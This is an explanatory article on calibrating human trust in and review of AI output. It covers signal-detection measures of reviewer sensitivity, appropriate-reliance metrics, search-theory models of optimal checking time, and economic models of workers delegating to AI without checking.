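# How skeptical people should be when reviewing AI output

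## What does it mean to trust an AI's output the right amount?

People increasingly check work that an AI system has done instead of doing it themselves. A programmer reads a code change that a model wrote and decides whether it goes into the product. An editor compares a machine-written summary with the original document. A reviewer is anyone who decides whether to accept, correct or reject such output, and reviewers fail in two opposite ways. Some let errors through because the output is usually right. Others distrust so much of it that checking takes more effort than the AI saves. Researchers studied both failures in people using autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers long before anyone reviewed a language model's output, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

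Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two failures in how people use automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make wrong decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they traced most often to false alarms. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

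### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. A person's beliefs about a system shape their attitude toward it, and that attitude shapes what they intend to do, but they act on the intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic mode and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

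People may also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, after a bad experience with it. The judge may still base a sentence on the score, either because there is no alternative or to hand off the responsibility. People who are inclined to trust automation are also not always careless at monitoring it. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See recount, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. That is one surprising result from one condition, but it is a reason not to infer what reviewers do from how they say they feel.

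Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also describe two properties that later discussions often omit. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A programmer who gives a coding assistant the same moderate trust for renaming variables and for handling passwords may be calibrated on average but still trust it far too little with the variables and far too much with the passwords.

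### Four outcomes and two reviewers

For a single output that is either right or wrong, and that the reviewer either accepts or rejects, there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (a false alarm) |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance (a miss) | Appropriate reliance (a caught error) |

How often reviewers override the AI is easy to measure, but it reveals very little about how well they review. Suppose Ana and Ben each review the same 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. Ana rejects 8 wrong outputs and 2 sound ones, while Ben rejects 1 wrong output and 9 sound ones. Both override the AI 10 percent of the time, but Ana catches 80 percent of the errors and Ben catches only 10 percent, which is what he would average by rejecting ten outputs at random. Of the 90 outputs Ben accepts, 9 are wrong,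 so the error rate is still 10 percent after his review.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the same point with ten yes-or-no decisions. The AI is right on seven, and the person follows it on seven. Final accuracy is 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent, depending on which seven the person follows. They call how often the person follows the AI the quantity of reliance, and how well the person chooses when to follow it the quality of reliance. In a yes-or-no task, overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one, so Ana would finish with 96 right decisions and Ben with 82, compared with 90 without any review.

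Their framework also implies a limit on how often a person can override an AI before doing worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations, a person who overrides more than 20 must end up less accurate than the AI, because at most 10 of those overrides can be corrections and the rest introduce errors. Too much distrust does less harm when reviewing code or prose, because rejecting a sound paragraph usually leads to a second look or a rewrite, which takes time but doesn't necessarily introduce an error.

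### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, provides a way to measure the difference between Ana and Ben. Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs tend to arouse more than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap because some errors look fine and some good work looks odd. Sensitivity is the distance between the two ranges. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts rejecting outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines both terms in the same way for an overseer of recommendations, with sensitivity as how well the overseer distinguishes flawed recommendations from sound ones and the criterion as how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting one.

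*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. Let H be the share of errors the reviewer catches and F the share of sound outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

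criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Ana, H is 0.80 and F is 2/90, so d′ is about 2.85. For Ben, both rates are 0.10, so d′ is zero. Ana's criterion is about 0.58 and Ben's is about 1.28, and a higher criterion means the reviewer demands more evidence before rejecting. Reviewers with equal override rates can therefore differ in their criteria as well as in d′.

Telling a reviewer to "be more skeptical" lowers the criterion without changing the overlap between the two ranges, so the reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more sound work. How much more sound work they reject for each additional error they catch depends on their sensitivity. The table shows how many of the 90 sound outputs a reviewer must reject to catch a given number of the 10 errors, assuming suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width.

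| Errors caught, of 10 | Sensitivity 0 (Ben) | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 2.85 (Ana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 14 | fewer than 1 |
| 8 | 72 | 39 | 2 |
| 9 | 81 | 55 | 5 |

Ana can reasonably be more suspicious, because catching a ninth error would mean about three more false alarms. Ben raises nine false alarms for every error caught at any level of suspicion, and more skepticism only makes Ben slower.

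A warning can prompt a reviewer to run the code or open the cited source. Sensitivity may well rise as a result, but only because the reviewer has new evidence. A reviewer who responds by rereading the same page more suspiciously gains nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection and lists what detection depends on, none of which is a matter of attitude. Cues to a fault have to be accessible and timely, and the overseer has to be able to notice them, which gaps in attention, motivation or training can prevent.

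*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. "Lenient" here means lenient toward the output, which corresponds to a high value of c. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reverses the scale by treating correct advice as the signal, so a negative value there means that a person tends to accept advice. In that model, a neutral bias works best when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, and a bias toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate. The best criterion therefore depends on the job, especially on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

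Accuracy scores can completely hide a shift in the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 1.16 for people working alone, 0.19 lower for those given a bare recommendation, and 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion close to that of people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per judgment, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about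 the task had higher sensitivity but showed no difference in criterion.

The criterion in that experiment was how much evidence people wanted before saying "the theme is there", not how much they wanted before rejecting the AI. Each person made only 20 judgments, so finding no difference in sensitivity is weak evidence that it was equal. The experiment still shows that an interface can change which mistakes people make without changing the total number.

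### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measures count how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. But the person may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers therefore borrowed a design from studies of human advice, in which a person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. For numerical answers, Eckhardt and colleagues give the usual measure as the weight of advice, which is how far the person's answer moved divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. Someone who estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. This measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should have relied on it.

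Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a pair of measures to fill that gap. They set aside every case where the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. Of the rest they ask two questions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, in what share did the person switch to the AI's answer?
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, in what share did the person hold to their own answer?

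A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so the two scores together distinguish both policies from good judgment.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative self-reliance of 72 percent and a relative AI reliance of 30 percent. This means that when they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time if the AI was wrong and 70 percent of the time if it was right. The researchers took the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but participants rejected right advice almost as often, which shows stubbornness and very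 little sensitivity to whether the AI was right.

A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was 39 percent, a difference from the first group at the edge of statistical significance, while self-reliance stayed at 69 percent. People in this group therefore kept their own answer about eight percentage points more often when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was right, so the highlighted words may have helped them a little to tell right advice from wrong. Neither group met the researchers' standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

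Both measures require the reviewer's own answer before seeing the AI's, as well as the correct answer, and ordinary review supplies neither. A programmer reviewing a 400-line change has not written a version of it beforehand, and if every reviewer did, delegating would save no work. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's, and that people who do commit to a first answer may anchor on it. The researchers in the experiment knew which hotel reviews were fake, but at work somebody has to establish the truth later, by carefully auditing a sample or waiting for faults to surface. If a fault never surfaces, the decision to accept the output is recorded as a good one.

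Calculating sensitivity and criterion requires the known truth but not the first answer, so they are easier to use in a workplace. But if a reviewer catches all three errors in a batch, the hit rate is 1 and the formula returns infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total, so 3 of 3 becomes 3.5 of 4. The result is then finite, but three errors are still too few to be good evidence about a person, so the estimate should draw on several batches.

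These measures are all even harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, observe that the measures were developed for systems that return a single label. A chatbot's answer can have correct facts but faulty logic, and a user may accept half of it, dispute the rest, and adopt its framing without noticing. The labels "accepted" and "wrong" therefore fit individual sentences or claims better than the whole output.

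### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

The four-outcome table can count cases of overreliance even when a reviewer follows the best available policy. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the reviewer cannot tell which answers are wrong. The reviewer's best policy is to accept all 100, but the table still counts accepting the ten wrong answers as overreliance.

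Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this confusion in published experiments. Teams that scored below the AI alone looked as if they should have followed it more, yet the researchers who ran those experiments attributed most of the loss to people accepting bad advice. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare three scores:

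- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to pay off
- Rm, the score of the same ideal decision-maker, forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participant did
- B, the participant's actual score

The gap between R and Rm is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between Rm and B is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining human and AI over always using the better of the two. Two people who start from the same first answers and follow the AI equally often can differ only in discrimination loss.

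They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but correcting the rate would have gained them very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so making participants warier would have addressed only a small part of the problem.

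The estimate of discrimination loss may be too high. When almost every case is unique, the main calculation lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcome itself, so it counts errors against people that no one could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which compares people with a less demanding standard, and their conclusions held.

### An objection to the whole idea

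Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and kept 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten compared only the final decision with the advice, ten used measures in the style of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person. These approaches can label the same behavior differently. When a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, that is appropriate reliance under the first approach but "beneficial over-reliance" under the last. In 20 of the 22 papers, participants gave an initial answer before seeing the advice, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a procedure that workplaces seldom follow and from people who do not do the job.

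Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question the goal of trusting AI the right amount. They write that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are meant to be different things, but researchers measure both in largely the same way, by counting how often users follow the AI. Both concepts also assume that someone can tell whether the output was correct, that the standard for correctness doesn't change, and that the decision has already been framed. In their example, a hiker is in fog with a storm coming, and a tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it, the reliance would be scored as appropriate, although waiting or turning back might have been wiser than taking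 either path.

A defender of the distinction between trust and reliance can accept the complaint that researchers count the same behavior under both names. Researchers can fix this by measuring trust with a questionnaire alongside the count, as Schemmer and colleagues did. When their AI's advice came with explanations, the rate of switching to correct advice rose from 30 to 39 percent, while average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. This fits Lee and See's claim that people's attitudes toward a system could differ from how they use it.

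On correctness and framing, the objection is mainly about scope, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined. Much of review involves questions with definite answers, such as whether a cited court case exists, whether a function returns the right value, or whether a summary's figures match the source. The original concept also allows trust to vary across a tool's functions. A hiker whose trust had the specificity that Lee and See describe would believe the tool about distances but not about storms.

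The defender cannot score cases where no one will ever know the right answer, or where the AI answered the wrong question well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance in such cases by outcomes, such as whether the user reached their goal. This extends the concept to more cases but makes the judgment depend partly on luck. The hiker's head injury would count as overreliance even if the left path had been the better bet.

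## How much checking is worth its cost?

A reviewer has to decide how long to look for faults, and then whether any doubts are strong enough to reject the output. Both decisions depend on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. With some simplifying assumptions, both have exact answers.

### How long to look

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search for something that may not be there. Its mathematics comes from search theory, which began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Lijo credits Koopman (1957) with the central result, which shows how best to distribute a limited search effort.

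Suppose an AI's draft has a fault with probability q, and the reviewer sets aside V minutes to check all of it. If there is a fault, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, for example, five minutes of checking finds 63 percent of faults, and another five minutes finds 63 percent of those that remain. A fault that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. A fault that the reviewer misses costs c minutes later on, often to someone else. The expected cost of checking and faults together is therefore

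V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c

The reviewer should plan another minute of checking only if it saves more than a minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft has a fault and the reviewer has not found it is q·exp(−V/κ). Another minute finds such a fault with a probability of roughly 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking should therefore stop when

q·exp(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, which Lijo writes as q†. If the AI's error rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. If the error rate is above q†, the best checking time is

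V* = κ ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed fault wastes 600 minutes. The break-even rate is then 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of faults caught | Drafts still faulty after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
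| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |

The break-even rate, q†, depends heavily on how much time a missed fault wastes. If a missed fault wastes one hour instead of ten, q† rises to 10 percent, and it makes sense to accept unchecked drafts from an AI that is wrong one time in ten. If a missed fault wastes a hundred hours, q† falls to about 0.08 percent.

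### Why a better AI makes the work faster but not cleaner

In the table, the share of drafts that are still faulty after review is the same for every AI error rate from 1 to 30 percent. This is because the reviewer stops once the chance of an unfound fault falls to q†, which takes longer with a worse AI. Improving the AI's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore saves the reviewer 11.5 minutes per draft but doesn't reduce the share of faulty drafts. Once the AI's error rate is below q†, the reviewer doesn't check at all, and only then does further improvement reduce that share.

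Making faults easier to find works differently. Suppose the AI links every figure to its source, which halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate also halves, to 0.42 percent, so half as many errors escape. With a 10 percent error rate, checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. With a 1 percent error rate, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because more checks are now worth the effort.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on overreliance in which participants engaged more with the AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. These findings support the direction of the model's predictions, but they don't show that people check for close to the best length of time.

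### Misjudging the error rate

A reviewer seldom knows q exactly. Suppose the reviewer believes the AI errs m times less often than it does, but still checks a little. Checking time then falls by κ ln m, and m times as many faults escape. At the best checking time, escaped faults cost κ minutes per draft more than catching them would have, so letting m times as many through adds κ(m − 1). After subtracting the checking time saved, the loss per draft is

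κ(m − 1 − ln m)

For instance, if an AI is wrong on 10 percent of drafts but the reviewer believes it is wrong on 1 percent, the reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12. As a result, 8.5 percent of drafts go out with a fault instead of 0.85 percent. The extra faults outweigh the time saved on checking, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

The same formula covers distrust when m is less than one. If the true rate is 3 percent and the reviewer believes it is 30 percent, checking takes about 18 minutes instead of 6. The 11.5 extra minutes prevent errors worth only 4.5 minutes, so the net loss is 7 minutes. The net loss from tenfold overtrust is almost five times as large, so Lijo advises erring toward distrust. When the estimate is off by a factor of two, the net loss is only 1.5 minutes for overtrust and 1 minute for distrust, so a rough estimate of the error rate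 is good enough.

This advice reverses when the AI's true error rate is below q†. Suppose the rate is 0.1 percent but the reviewer believes it is 10 percent. The reviewer spends 12.3 minutes checking each draft and saves about half a minute on average by preventing errors, which wastes about 12 minutes per draft. The best policy at that rate is to check nothing. This case will become more common as AI systems improve, and reviewers who keep checking as much as an older system required will waste more and more time.

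### When checking may stop

To stop checking safely, a reviewer needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate, q†. If the error rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row are all sound is (1 − q)^k. After k sound drafts in a row, the reviewer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than q† if (1 − q†)^k is 5 percent or less. That takes about 3/q† audits in a row that find no faults, or 352 in Lijo's example, all on the same kind of task.

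The audits have to be thorough. In this model, a nine-minute review finds only 83 percent of faults, so a draft that passes may still be faulty. A 25-minute audit finds more than 99 percent, but 352 of them take about 147 hours. Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.1 percent has only a 70 percent chance of producing 352 sound drafts in a row, and after a single fault the reviewer needs a longer run of audits to make the same claim. If a missed fault would waste a hundred hours, the reviewer needs about 3,600 clean audits. A small team may never produce that many drafts of one kind, in which case it has no statistical basis for dropping review at those stakes.

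### How much evidence to demand before rejecting

In Lijo's search model, any fault the reviewer finds is real. In practice, reviewers also have doubts about sound work. Let p be the probability that an output is faulty, given everything the reviewer has seen. Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm, and let C_miss be how much more it costs to miss a fault than to catch it. The expected cost of rejecting is (1 − p)·C_fa, and the expected cost of accepting is p·C_miss. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

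p > C_fa/(C_fa + C_miss)

If a false alarm wastes 20 minutes and a missed error wastes 600, a reviewer should reject a draft, or at least look further, when the chance of an error is above 20/620, or 3.2 percent. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure that a draft is sound still sees a 5 percent chance of an error, which is above that threshold. If both mistakes wasted the same amount of time, the threshold would be 50 percent.

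How much evidence it takes to reach 3.2 percent depends on error prevalence, meaning the share of outputs that are faulty. Evidence can be measured by how many times likelier it is to appear in a faulty output than in a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer should reject when this ratio exceeds

L = [(1 − q)/q] × [C_fa/C_miss]

At a prevalence of 10 percent, L is 0.3. A ratio below 1 favors the output, so the reviewer needs evidence that the draft is sound before accepting it. At 1 percent, L is 3.3, so the reviewer needs evidence against the draft before rejecting it. At 0.1 percent, L is 33, and a vague sense that something looks odd is almost never enough to reject the draft.

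If suspicion again follows two normal curves of equal width, the best criterion is ln(L)/d′, where d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. The next table shows the results of using this criterion at the same costs for Ana, whose d′ was 2.85, and for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.

| Error prevalence | Ana: faults caught | Ana: sound work rejected | Sensitivity 1: faults caught | Sensitivity 1: sound work rejected |
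|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 16% | 96% | 76% |
| 1% | 84% | 3% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 0.4% | 0.1% | almost none |

Ana should catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, so a falling catch rate does not by itself prove that a reviewer has become careless. The weaker reviewer is hardly useful at these costs. This reviewer should reject nearly everything when 10 percent of outputs are faulty and accept nearly everything when 0.1 percent are, so their judgment matters only between those rates.

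When 10 percent of outputs were wrong, Ana's criterion was 0.58. According to the formula, that would be the best choice if a miss were about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the best criterion is −0.42, and Ana accepts outputs far too readily.

Searching a draft and finding no fault lowers the probability that it has one, but a short search may not lower it enough to justify accepting the draft. If the AI is wrong on 10 percent of drafts, an unread draft is well above the 3.2 percent threshold. With κ at 5, the probability of a fault is still 5.7 percent after three minutes of finding nothing, and it takes about six minutes to fall below the threshold. Under these assumptions, a reviewer with only three minutes should send the draft back instead of accepting it.

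### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the search model by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review one-page briefs, each with nine financial figures for three companies. Each draft had either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter. Claude could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error.

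When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96 percent of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10 percent upward it always checked every line.

Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts of which 30 percent were wrong, but told it that the rate was 3 percent. It made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when it was told the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. Using the study's time values for lookups and missed errors, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer still corrected every error its lookups exposed, and it missed errors only in reviews where it never looked up a line that would have exposed one. Telling it to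 treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

Another part of the experiment shows how the clean-audit rule can save work. Lijo's smaller drafting model made no natural errors in 140 briefs, so its error rate is below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. About 67 clean audits would have been enough to show that the rate was below the 4.5 percent break-even point. An AI reviewer that had no information about this record checked every line of 20 of these drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

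The experiment tested one AI model, not people, and the model's instructions stated the costs. People rarely have such exact figures or do such arithmetic. Human recruiters have also put in less effort when they had a better AI, but that doesn't show they weighed costs this way.

Lijo also reexamines an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. The time saved justified the lower accuracy only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes. The result could mean that consultants trusted GPT-4 too much, but as Lijo acknowledges, it could also mean that they judged it correctly and had little at stake in the experiment.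 Researchers could test these explanations by varying the stakes.

### When review takes a quarter as long as the work

Some jobs take much longer than five or ten minutes to review. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had industry professionals judge AI models' work on tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks they analyzed most closely, they estimated that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long, just to review an AI's attempt.

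They then calculated how much time an expert saves by asking GPT-5 for one draft, reviewing it, and redoing the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to a human expert's work 39 percent of the time. If the expert accepts only those drafts, the process is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Asking for a new draft after every rejection makes it 1.39 times as fast. Graders preferred the older GPT-4o's draft only 12.5 percent of the time, and using it once before redoing the failures was slower than not using AI.

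In a reanalysis, Lijo points out that the 1.12 speedup assumes every rejected draft needs a complete redo. If rejected drafts could be fixed in no time, the speedup would be 3.56. The real figure lies between the two. Even a perfect AI could not exceed the upper limit as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models produce better drafts, but exceeding that limit would require faster review or reviewing only some of the output.

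The 109 minutes is a stand-in for ordinary review time. It measures how long graders took the first time they compared work on a given task, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviewers to get faster with practice. They also assume that review catches every unacceptable draft, and they leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Other experts who looked at GPT-5's losing drafts rated about 3 percent of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. A few such errors could outweigh all the time saved.

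### When someone else pays for the mistakes

The cost c in Lijo's model includes losses to other people. If a reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a missed fault, the reviewer's break-even rate rises from 0.85 percent to 10 percent. If the AI is wrong on 10 percent of drafts, the reviewer's best choice is to check nothing, and 10 percent of drafts go out with a fault. Better information about the AI would not change this, because the reviewer already knows the error rate.

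*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The more effort the worker puts into checking, the more of the AI's errors they find, and if they find one, they redo the task. The worker picks the option that is best for them, while the employer cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

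In their numerical example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 1 and the employer's by 0.3. Suppose the task takes 2.5 units of effort by hand and the worker is bad at spotting AI errors. The worker's payoff is 2.0 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating without checking. The worker therefore delegates, which lowers the employer's payoff from 6.75 to 4.9.

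Small differences in checking ability can cause large differences in behavior. Among faster workers, who need 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand, one just below a certain threshold of checking ability does everything by hand, while one just above it delegates everything and catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors. The two are almost equally able and well off, but the one who delegates succeeds 74.1 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, and the employer is slightly worse off with the better checker.

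In the basic model, checking effort among workers who already delegate rises gradually from zero as ability increases. Effort jumps instead if the first few minutes of checking reveal few faults or take a lot of effort, for example because a programmer has to understand much of a codebase before seeing any fault. One worker may then check carefully while another who is only slightly less able does not check at all.

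A better AI can also lower the quality of the finished work. Consider a worker who needs 1 unit of effort to do a task by hand and cannot spot AI errors at all. When the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the worker delegates, and the success rate falls to 70 percent. Raising the worker's reward for success sometimes helps, depending on the worker's abilities. Paying directly for checking makes checked delegation more common, but the employer must be able to observe real checking, not just time spent with a document open.

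Limits on time can also lead people to use AI output unchecked. When Huang and colleagues restrict how much effort a worker can spend, some workers who would have done the task by hand delegate it unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms have a similar incentive to use unverified output because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. Cheaper drafts alone don't change Lijo's break-even rate, which depends only on checking, repair and damage. But if the number of drafts grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, time spent checking one draft leaves less for the others.

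The model from Huang and colleagues shows that rational workers could behave in these ways, not how often they do. They illustrate it with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got every finding right in 44.7 percent of cases, compared with 39.5 percent with the AI and 36.8 percent for the AI alone. From this they infer that the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. But their model doesn't allow for false alarms, so they excluded cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI. The example therefore shows how to fit the model but doesn't test it.

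### Where the assumptions fail

Lijo finds that a better AI doesn't change how many errors get past review. This is the search model's most surprising result and also the one that depends most on its assumptions.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one fault. If a draft has several unrelated faults and the reviewer can search for all of them at once, the formula still works, with q as the average number of faults per draft. At two faults per draft, the formula gives a checking time of 27 minutes. But faults often have a common cause. A wrong exchange rate at the top of a spreadsheet spoils many figures below it, and an AI that misunderstood one instruction may have misunderstood others. Finding one fault is then a reason to keep looking for longer than planned. Stopping at the first fault is safe only if there is no second one. In the one-fault model, a reviewer who stops there lets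 slightly more faulty drafts through when the AI is better. The share is 0.60 percent of all drafts when the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time and 0.84 percent when it is wrong 2 percent of the time.

The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate for the task at hand. An average error rate over many tasks is a poor guide to how long to check any one of them. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four AI models on six kinds of document work that financial firms do. One was right on 92.7 percent of items overall but on only 31.9 percent when it had to reconcile account balances. A reviewer who relied on the overall figure would underestimate the error rate on reconciliation by a factor of more than nine. With the figures in Lijo's example, that mistake would waste about 30 minutes per item.

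An AI's stated confidence can help reviewers decide what to check if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Ahuja found that when a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any checks. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share of output that needed review fell to 49 percent, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1 percent limit in 17 of 20 cases. But on summaries of real company filings, stated confidence was almost useless, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Reviewers therefore need to test stated confidence on each kind of task before relying on it to skip checks.

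The exponential form assumes that each minute of checking is equally likely to reveal a fault that is still there. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called this assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but noted that it had definite drawbacks in others. The assumption fails in Lijo's own experiment, where nine lookups covered every line and caught every planted error, whereas an exponential search never finds everything. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held, but overtrust still never made the work slower or left fewer errors in it.

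The result changes more seriously if the reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a draft before they can find any faults, after which the search proceeds as before. With the figures in Lijo's example, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 3.8 percent instead of 0.85 percent. The reviewer spends about 17.5 minutes per draft just above that rate and none just below it. If the AI's error rate improves from 4 percent to 3.7 percent, the reviewer stops checking, and the share of drafts that go out with a fault rises from 0.85 percent to 3.7 percent. The reviewer is right to stop, because the time saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors, but the work becomes less reliable for the people who use it even though the AI has improved.

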